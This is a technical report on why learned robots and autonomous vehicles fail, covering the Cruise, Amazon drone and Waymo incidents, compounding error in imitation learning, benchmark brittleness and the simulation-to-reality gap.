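A robot can classify an object correctly and still mispredict where it will go. In April 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, recalled software on 300 vehicles because the software could mispredict the movement of jointed vehicles such as articulated buses and tractor-trailers, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023).

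Six months later, on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below count back from the moment the car hit her.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. The pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction at 7.9 seconds, after their light had turned green. The Cruise car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane before it arrived, at 5.3 seconds. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

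Then oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds, the Cruise software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not check for collisions between other road users, so it did not identify the risk. The Nissan hit her at 2.9 seconds, in view of the Cruise car's camera. The software stopped tracking her at 2.0 seconds and after that tracked her only intermittently.

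The first impact had carried the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane by 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was doing 18.4 mph. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking at that point. The software did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before the collision, when the car had already covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, and was no longer reliably tracking her as a person.

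The car could have slowed, without predicting exactly what would happen, during the almost two seconds when the pedestrian stood in traffic in the next lane before the Nissan hit her. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in 4.8 metres from 18.4 mph, but in only 2.6 metres from 13.5 mph. Cruise employees, who used the phrase "insane hypothetical", called it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an event. That is a reasonable defence for the half-second in which she was thrown, which few systems could have predicted in detail.

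This is the only accident here in which the documents identify a relevant part as learned, but that model's first prediction was correct. The larger gap was that nobody had built the software to work out what would follow if two other road users collided.

### When the robot misjudges its own state

The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian with its left front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its collision detector had wrongly registered an impact from the side, and the software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

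The car's bodywork hid much of the area close to it from its lidar, which contributed to the misjudgement of the pedestrian's position. The software also had the car's own position wrong. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it did not register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, so the car tried to reach a place where it more or less already was. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

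The car stopped because one of its wheels slipped as her body resisted its motion. The slip put the software into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after impact, which brought the car to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected by video within about five seconds of the impact, but the manoeuvre was already under way.

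The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the subsequent recall of 950 vehicles in the closing summary of its investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise said the defect could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path, and that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was. The documents do not identify the collision detector as learned. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the accident falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazardous behaviour without a malfunction.

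California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The department objected to the company's conduct as well as its car. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator. Cruise later stopped operating altogether.

Two crashes of Amazon drones are a simpler case, because the software got only the height wrong. On 16 December 2024, at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 returning from a practice delivery cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg reporting, explains that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing, which makes it turn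 off the propellers.

A software update is well established as the cause of the faulty readings, but the role of rain is disputed. Bloomberg described the drones as flying through light rain and, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power, with no mention of rain.

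The drone's predecessor had two metal switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, its software confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have cut the power. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. It calls Bloomberg's account misleading and says it found other ways to replicate the switches' function. It also says it added more sensor inputs after the crashes so that a single bad lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, which suggests that one could in December 2024.

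Nobody outside Amazon seems to know whether a learned component produced the height estimate. A company spokesperson declined to describe how the system works.

### Right scene, wrong response

The causes of Waymo's recent failures are harder to identify, because most public accounts describe what the cars did but include little about what they had detected. The clearest case involves school buses, which US drivers must stop for when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because its cars could pass such buses "after initially slowing or stopping", as Reuters put it in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published in The Straits Times. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.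 Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

When a Waymo car stops for a bus and then wrongly drives on, it may have recognised the bus and its signals but responded incorrectly, or it may have stopped for a large vehicle in the road without recognising what the lights meant, which is a failure of perception. Waymo would need to repair a different part of the system in each case.

Waymo's first repair may not have stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it had opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall fixed the defect. Most of the violations came after November 2025, when Waymo said all the cars had the new software. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB has been investigating the same behaviour separately. Waymo says it has made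 significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

Human help can also fail. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and moved on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this detail needs confirmation from an official document. If it is accurate, the car asked for help when unsure, as a cautious design should.

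The same article reports that in late April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. By that account, the car perceived the possible hazard but responded to it inadequately. Waymo has since excluded roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it works on a technical fix. This narrows the operational design domain but leaves the faulty response in place for floods elsewhere.

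Two further recalls followed on 19 November 2026. The first was issued because Waymo cars might enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that California had barred the company's cars from its freeways that month after several of them entered active construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway driving across the US. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. Head Topics counts at least 13 entries into closed construction zones within five weeks in the spring of 2026, starting with a car in Phoenix that drove past a ramp closure sign. Neither account makes clear whether the car failed to read the sign or read it and drove on, so these cases could belong under missed objects instead.

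The second recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Before the collision that led to it, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, so it had detected the officer and interpreted the signals. The problem arose when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, although the signals presumably still applied. Waymo completed a software update to address this on 6 November.

Neither Reuters report identifies the part at fault in any of these cases or says whether it was learned. Waymo's descriptions of its system suggest that learned networks do much of the interpreting and planning, but they are too general to show what caused a particular manoeuvre.

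### What the accidents have in common

In the two accidents with the fullest records, no part of the car had broken. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash, and Exponent found none in the Cruise car. A monitor that checks for failed sensors and crashed programs would have found nothing wrong with either car.

The main problem in the Uber and Cruise accidents was that the software stopped using information it had already recorded. Uber's car had nearly six seconds of measurements of a person moving towards its lane, but its software discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label. Cruise's car had a camera image of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and later images of her legs beside its own wheel. Its software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and once the car had stopped, nothing in the software linked the person who had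 just disappeared with the object the car had just run over. The Waymo collision with the hidden officer looks similar, at least from the little that Reuters reports.

People learn early in life that objects continue to exist when out of sight, but a robot needs tracking software to remember an object when the sensors lose it or its label changes. If the software keeps every lost object in memory, however, the car may brake for people who left long ago. Uber delayed its emergency braking for a related reason, the fear of false alarms. In both cases the engineers were trading missed hazards against false alarms, and a detector's accuracy figure does not show which error they preferred to risk.

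Backups were also missing or weak. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking and relied on one operator to pay attention through long, uneventful stretches. Amazon had removed the landing switches. Cruise's remote staff could not have intervened in the twentieth of a second between the car's stop and its next movement. In the Cruise crash, the car caused the second injury by pulling over, a response that was meant to make the car safe and is sensible after many collisions.

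The evidence that neural networks themselves caused these accidents is limited. Only Cruise's motion predictor is documented as learned, and the documented repairs at Uber and Cruise included changes to how the software used its own outputs. Learned perception makes errors like those in Tempe likely, but the hand-written rules around it determined how much harm those errors did.

### What chosen accidents reveal about frequency

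These accidents can't be used to estimate how often robots fail, because they were selected for being severe, strange or embarrassing. Even for the 19 school bus violations in Austin, it is impossible to tell whether such failures were rare or routine without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met there. The violations would amount to 0.1% of encounters if the cars had met 19,000 buses, and to nearly 10% if they had met 200.

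Mild failures are less likely to get a full public investigation, as well as less likely to make the news, so a collection of official reports will make failures look more harmful on average than they are. In November 2025, for example, an MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas, and then made a controlled landing. FLYING reports that the NTSB classified this as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, although the Federal Aviation Administration opened an inquiry.

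Cruise's record gives some idea of how much such a collection leaves out. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five of them, or about one in 220, involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. The ratio is rough because Cruise decided which reports counted as conflicts. The injury counts also differ between sources. The law firm's report, citing a company blog post, calls the October 2023 accident the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. The two counts may cover different periods or different kinds of driving, but neither source explains the difference.

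A clean record does not rule out a serious flaw. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's log showed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged it while it was stopped. In one of the remaining two, an Uber car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, an operator who had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car. Nothing in the log showed that the software had no way to handle a person whose label kept changing as she crossed the road. Someone reading it in early March 2018 could reasonably have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

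Accidents tell investigators more about how often a failure will occur when they repeat. Two drones fell at Pendleton within four minutes, and two hit the crane at Tolleson within nine. The vehicles in a fleet usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in all of them and to cause failures under the same conditions. Once investigators understand the mechanism, how often it will cause failures depends partly on how often those conditions occur, such as cranes going up between two scans or pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That can be easier to estimate than how often a network makes errors in general.

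A vehicle can also have a low crash rate and a serious recurring fault. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. That can be true even though its cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, because a car can do this many times before a child steps out in front of a bus.

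## How small errors grow in learned control

In the accidents above, hand-written rules often determined whether a perception error became a collision. A policy that imitates people can also fail because its own movements lead to situations that are rare in its training data. Suppose a network is trained to steer on recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. On new recordings, its output matches the driver's action 999 times out of 1,000. On the road, one wrong action puts the car half a metre left of where the driver would have been. The training recordings contain few images from that position and few examples of steering back from it. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car moves further from the situations in the training data.

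This growth of small errors is called compounding error. A test on recorded data can't reveal it, because the next image in a recording depends on what the driver did, not on what the network would have done.

### One mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy picks a different action from the expert in situations that the expert gets into. The bound follows in four steps:

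1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation where ε applies.
2. The probability of at least one mistake during the task is at most the sum of the error probabilities of all the steps, which is εT.
3. After the first mistake, the policy may be in a situation that the expert never met, where ε reveals nothing about its accuracy. In the worst case every step then costs 1, or T in all.
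4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T.

If J stands for expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound on the extra cost is 10. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be εT, or 0.1. To guarantee 0.1 despite compounding, the policy would need an error rate of one in 100,000.

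The figure of 10 is attainable. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of getting the first step wrong, makes no other mistakes on the expert's path, and can never recover. The average error rate is still 0.001, and a tenth of all runs have 100 bad steps. If the same errors are spread evenly over the task, the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite another case, in which a predictor takes its own previous output as its input. The expected number of mistakes there is

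T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 4.7 for the same ε and T. In all these cases, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the cost, as long as εT is small. At T = 1,000 the bound reaches 1,000, the highest cost possible, and no longer guarantees anything.

This limit describes the worst case, and many robots do much better. A car that drifts slightly may still see a road much like the ones in its training data and steer back. Even a perfectly estimated error rate on recorded data therefore does not determine how the robot will perform.

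### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

The bound is so high because the training data contains only situations the expert reached. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting data from situations the robot reaches, with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then controls the robot, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the robot reached. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not lead the robot into situations that a better one would never reach.

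With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The constant does not grow with T.

The value of u depends on the task, and DAgger can teach a policy to recover from mistakes only where recovery is possible. If an expert driver can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane in half a second, a mistake adds at most about five steps of error. With ε_N = 0.001 and T = 100, the middle term is then 0.5. If a robot arm knocks over a bottle that nobody can set upright with that gripper, the mistake adds error at every remaining step. Then u can be as large as T, the middle term returns to 10, and DAgger's guarantee is no better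 than that of ordinary imitation.

DAgger also requires more of the people involved. Someone has to let a half-trained policy act, and an expert has to name the right steering angle for a car they are not steering. The number of rounds required for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. ε_N can also be larger than the original ε, because one network must fit the expert's behaviour both on and off the normal path. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods in tests without physical risk, using a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

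### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The arguments so far treat each action as either right or wrong. That works for pressing a button in a game, but a network's steering angle almost never matches a driver's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the size of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n training examples, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. In that case ε, as defined earlier, is 1 and the bound is useless. The paper therefore examines how the size of the error grows once the policy acts.

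How small errors grow depends on whether the physical system is *stable*, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away. Under the definition used here, the distance between two runs shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a fixed multiplier and the effect of any new differences in the actions. If ρ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 1, a displacement of one centimetre shrinks to 0.35 centimetres in ten steps. Small errors look harmless in such a system, because even the effects of a one-millimetre disturbance on every step never add up to more than ten millimetres.

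Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can still be harmful. In their family of constructed problems, the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. A learner can make its error on the expert's data small, but on at least one of these problems its error in operation over T steps is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a cap. The value of 1.05^T is only 1.6 after ten steps and 131 after 100, but it exceeds 17,000 after 200. If the system may be unstable on its own, the factor is 2^T, and ten steps are enough to turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 1. The numbers 1.05 and 2 come from the constructions and are not measurements of any real robot.

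The result for stable systems holds under these conditions:

- The learner does not know how the system responds to actions.
- It cannot try anything out or ask the expert further questions.
- The demonstrations cover too narrow a range of situations.
- The policy reacts only to the current state, its output changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

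For unstable systems, the last condition is unnecessary, and no policy escapes if the system has enough dimensions.

A simplified version of the argument shows why small errors grow. Let x be the robot's deviation from the expert's path, and suppose each step changes it to either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is now the robot's action. The expert never left the path, so the demonstrations do not show which rule is true. A smooth policy responds to small deviations with an action close to kx, for some fixed k. With k = −1.1, the deviation disappears in one step under the first rule but more than doubles on every step under the second. The best compromise is k = 0, which lets the deviation grow by 10% a step under either rule, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

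A policy that alternates between −1.1x and 1.1x removes the deviation within two steps under either rule, although it may briefly increase the deviation first. The policy violates the last condition in the list because its action depends on the time as well as the state.

This simplified system is unstable on its own. The system in the full proof would settle down if the robot did nothing, but copying the expert in one direction makes it unstable in another. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this second system, and random actions did better over time than any of the trained policies. During training, the error of ordinary imitation fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in operation, so the version with the best score on recorded data was among the worst in operation.

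### Action chunks and deliberate disturbance

Two techniques that robot builders already use can stop this growth under the right conditions. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them *open-loop*, meaning before the policy receives a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that with long enough chunks on a stable system, the squared error in operation is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. During a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own deviations and amplify them, and the system's stability shrinks them. The chunks can be fairly short because the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

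This guarantee holds only if the robot executes the chunk. It doesn't apply to a policy that predicts fifty actions but takes a new observation after each one. In simulated tests on a difficult tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate drastically, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. Executing longer chunks also makes the robot slower to react. If someone reaches into the workspace just after a chunk begins, the policy won't take account of it until the chunk ends.

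Chunking also depends on the system being stable, and Zhang and colleagues themselves write that it is "not a silver bullet". Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only chooses where the gripper should go, while a fast conventional controller moves it there and corrects disturbances. But a walking robot falls over if it stops correcting its balance.

For systems that are not stable on their own, one proposal is to change the demonstrations. While the expert controls the robot, a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions and records the actions the expert intended. The data then includes the expert's recoveries from small deviations. Only some of the demonstrations should include disturbances, because the disturbances also push the robot off the expert's normal path. If every demonstration includes them, some error remains no matter how much data is collected.

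Zhang and colleagues conclude that DAgger's repeated queries to an expert are unnecessary in theory if the expert can recover from disturbances and both the system and the expert's behaviour are smooth. In one simulated running task, adding random disturbances worked about as well as DAgger and similar methods. The proof does not cover abrupt changes in contact, such as when a gripper touches a glass, because the system's response is not smooth there.

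Simchowitz and colleagues also discuss *diffusion policies*, networks that start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. The randomness of their actions can vary with the situation, so the strongest form of the result for stable systems does not apply to them. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary imitation, and chunking improved them further.

### Shortcuts

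A policy can also pick the right action for the wrong reason. The standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that show the light can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking well. This is *shortcut learning*, and researchers call it *causal confusion* when the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as the cause of that action.

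Suppose a one-minute recording has 600 frames, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The brake indicator light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong on two frames, so it is 99.7% accurate on the recording. When it drives, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

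Shortcuts and compounding error can produce the same collision. A policy with compounding error behaves well in familiar situations and gets worse as it leaves them, whereas a policy that relies on a shortcut goes wrong as soon as its cue stops matching the true cause. This can happen on the first step, even in the middle of the lane.

An engineer can test for a shortcut without moving the robot, by editing one object in a recorded image. If blacking out the dashboard light changes the braking command and removing the pedestrian does not, the policy relies on the light. To test for compounding error, the engineer places the robot at increasing distances from the demonstrated path and compares the policy's actions with an expert's. An error that grows steadily with distance indicates that the demonstrations did not cover those situations.

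The remedies differ too. More recordings from the same car will reduce ordinary mistakes, but the light will predict braking just as well in the new recordings. DAgger can help, because the expert would label frames in which a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. Chunking does not help, because a policy that has chosen the wrong movement will carry it out for longer.

Engineers can also sometimes trace a shortcut to the training demonstrations that taught it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's later successes and failures. Engineers can use these estimates to decide which demonstrations to remove, including ones that teach a misleading correlation.

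### High benchmark scores and small changes

Researchers now usually report success rates for vision-language-action models on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind many of the calibration figures above. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. The instruction, objects and background do not change, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts that are hard to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

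Zhou and colleagues built a version of the benchmark that changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it, with 50 attempts per task. They report that the models had succeeded in over 90% of attempts on the standard benchmark, although Zollo and Zemel measured only 53% for OpenVLA on the longest tasks. When the objects moved or the task changed slightly, success fell to nearly zero. The best result they single out is π0.5's 38% on one set of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

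OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues note that π0.5 is larger and had more varied training data, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped.

Their most informative experiments work like the edited image of the dashboard. A robot arm was instructed to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still picked up the dressing. Its movements stayed nearly the same, so they depended far more on the general layout of the scene than on the object or the words. Compounding error can't explain this, because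 the arm headed for the wrong place from the start.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when a single instruction asked for both. They attribute this to the model not understanding how the two steps fit together. But once the bowl is on the stove, the arm starts from a different position and the scene may no longer look like any demonstration of turning the stove on, which could also explain the failure. Asking the model only to turn on the stove, with the bowl already there, would help separate the two explanations.

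The results for language are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as severely sensitive to rephrased instructions, but also as apparently stable under them, and they attribute the apparent stability to overfitting. If the training data pairs each scene with a single instruction, a model can fit the data without learning what the words mean. This is consistent with the finding in *Encoded but Not in Control* that changing the instruction affected the predicted actions but did not determine where the arm went.

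All of this took place in simulation, and none of the changes moved the camera, though a knock can easily do so on a real robot. The size of a drop also depends on the starting score. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore compares each model's score with its own score on the unchanged tasks, using the same test software for both. This distinguishes a model that falls from 95% to 60% from one that scores 60% on both.

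Success rates on real robots are harder to interpret without such changes. Huang and colleagues tested a real arm that failed in half of its attempts to fold a towel. Drift, a shortcut or the difficulty of folding cloth could have caused the failures. Gao and colleagues give a similar example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and the missed grasp alone does not show which.

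### Erratic and smooth failures

Agia distinguishes two forms of failure in operation. In an *erratic* failure, the policy's successive decisions are inconsistent. For example, an arm might start to pass an obstacle on the left, switch to the right at the next decision and then switch back. The motion would look jerky or hesitant, and a runtime monitor can check for the inconsistency by comparing successive action chunks where they overlap.

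In a *task-progression* failure, the movement can be smooth and consistent but no longer serves the task, as when the arm closes its gripper on empty air and carries nothing to the basket. The motors and controller are working normally, and the policy's confidence may remain high. This form is the more dangerous of the two for a robot working unsupervised, because detecting it requires knowing what the task should have achieved by that point.

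The way a robot fails does not reliably reveal the cause. Compounding error can make a robot jerk between two plans in an unfamiliar situation, or make a car drift steadily out of its lane. Shortcuts probably lead to smooth failures more often, because the scene resembles those the policy was trained on.

### More data and practice on the robot

More demonstrations reduce the error on the expert's path, but in the worst case they reduce the error in operation only slowly. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' problems, the error falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the growth factor by 131, so keeping the final error the same would take 131², or about 17,000, times as many demonstrations.

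The range of the data matters more. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids exponential error growth, even on systems that are unstable on their own, if the expert's control keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. The error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. To counter shortcuts, the data needs situations in which the misleading cue and the true cause do not occur together, such as bottles in unusual places. People can deliberately vary only the cues they have thought of, and even a large dataset can lack the necessary combination.

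Reinforcement learning on the robot addresses compounding error directly, because the policy practises in the situations that its own actions create. The exponential results assume that the learner cannot try anything out, so they do not apply here. They also cover *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings, if the recordings come from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open the benefits and limits of practice on the robot.

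Practice can also expose a shortcut, but only if the cue and the cause don't always occur together and the reward depends on which one the robot follows. A robot that always practises with the bottle in the same place can succeed without learning to locate it.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, lists several difficulties with practice on real robots, including the need to reset equipment after each attempt, hardware failures and the risk of irreversible harm to people nearby. Sensors also give only a partial and noisy record, so it takes many trials to establish that a change has made the robot better. Practice in simulation avoids most of these problems, but the policy then has to cope with the differences between the simulator and the world. The survey finds that robots still generalise unevenly when objects, bodies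 or working conditions change, and that recovery from an unfamiliar failure in service still depends largely on a person diagnosing the problem or demonstrating a fix.

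## How much error simulation, driving and surgery can tolerate

A robot arm that misses its grasp wastes a moment of computing time in a simulator or a few seconds in a warehouse, but in surgery the same mistake can tear tissue. *Error tolerance* is the rate and size of component errors that an application can withstand before harm becomes unacceptable. It depends on the application as well as the network, so a policy that is reliable enough for one job can be far too unreliable for another.

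### Six factors

Six factors determine how much error a use can absorb:

- severity, or how bad the harm would be
- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo it
- exposure, which here means how often the robot is in a situation where an error could hurt someone (in failure statistics, the same word means the miles or operations over which people count failures)
- the time between the error and the harm
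- the chance that a person or another part of the system corrects the error in that time
- the availability of a safe *fallback*, something the robot can do when it cannot safely go on, such as stopping or handing over

Let r be the number of component errors per hour, e the share of them that occur when someone could get hurt, u the probability that nothing prevents such an error from causing harm, and h the average harm when nothing does. Then

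expected harm per hour = r × e × u × h

Exposure determines e; time, correction and fallback determine u; and severity and reversibility determine h. If H is the most harm per hour that people will accept, the use can tolerate H/(e × u × h) errors per hour.

Suppose a detector makes one error an hour, and one error in 100 occurs with a person in the robot's path. Tracking software and a backup sensor catch 99% of those, and a tenth of the rest injure someone. The result is one injury per 100,000 hours. Without the tracking and the backup, the same detector would injure someone every 1,000 hours. But multiplying averages can greatly underestimate the injury rate, because fog, for example, makes the detector err more often and the backup less likely to catch its errors.

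The car industry uses a coarser version of this calculation. Under its ISO 26262 standard, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), where C3 means that the driver and other people involved can hardly prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with the strictest engineering required at D. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic would plausibly rate S3 and E4. With nobody at the wheel, it would also rate C3, which gives level D. If almost any driver could prevent the collision, it would rate C1 instead, which gives level B.

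The controllability rating combines time, correction and fallback. Reversibility has no separate rating, although severity partly reflects it. A favourable controllability rating can be unreliable, as the Tempe crash showed, because Uber relied on an operator who was looking at her phone.

### Failure without consequences

Simulation tolerates almost any error rate during training. A simulated fall injures nobody and damages nothing, the program resets the robot at once, and the policy can try again as often as the available computing allows. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that trains a four-legged robot inside a neural network that predicts the robot's motion. For each update of the policy, 4,096 simulated robots move for two seconds, a total of 2.3 hours of robot time. In the physical world, as Gao and colleagues point out, a failed attempt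 may break something or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue.

This tolerance ends when the policy moves to a real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) defines the *reality gap as* the differences between the simulated and real environments, and the *performance gap* as the resulting difference in a policy's results. A policy can do well despite a large reality gap if the differences don't affect its task.

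Their review lists many things that simulators leave out or simplify:

- **Contact and friction.** Real materials deform, and friction changes with speed. Simulators often treat a contact as a single point or a spring.
- **Sensor noise.** Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size. Real noise depends on distance, surfaces and temperature, and errors in successive measurements are often related.
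- **Delay.** Simulated motors usually respond instantly, whereas real ones lag and messages arrive late or not at all.
- **People.** Simulated people tend to follow set patterns with basic reactions. Someone who behaves strangely appears only if a programmer has thought of that behaviour.

*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) notes that simulators can also differ from reality in how they define success. A simulator may count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture, and more realistic images of the part would not fix this.

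### Training on many wrong simulators

One wrong simulator parameter can make a policy fail on a real robot. To lift a 0.5 kg object between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least mg/2μ, where m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.8 in the simulator, the minimum is 3.1 newtons, so a policy can learn to press with 4 newtons and never drop the object in simulation. If the real μ is 0.4, the minimum rises to 6.1 newtons and the same policy fails every time.

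*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different friction, masses, lighting, textures, noise and delays. If μ varies between 0.3 and 1.0 and the policy cannot sense it, the gripper has to press with at least 8.2 newtons to succeed in every version. That force also works at the real value of 0.4, but it may crush something fragile. The policy still fails on a wet object with a μ of 0.2, which needs 12.3 newtons, because randomisation protects only against differences the engineers chose to vary, within the ranges they chose.

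Recent papers compare success rates in simulation and on real robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) does so for picking and stacking, *UniBYD* (2025) for a dexterous hand, and *Zero-HLM* (2026) for a humanoid robot. In *SimRetract* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand.

| Task and training | Simulation | Real robot |
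|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, plain randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Pick and place, the paper's own method | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking, plain randomisation | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Stacking, automatic randomisation | 85.3% | 65.1% |
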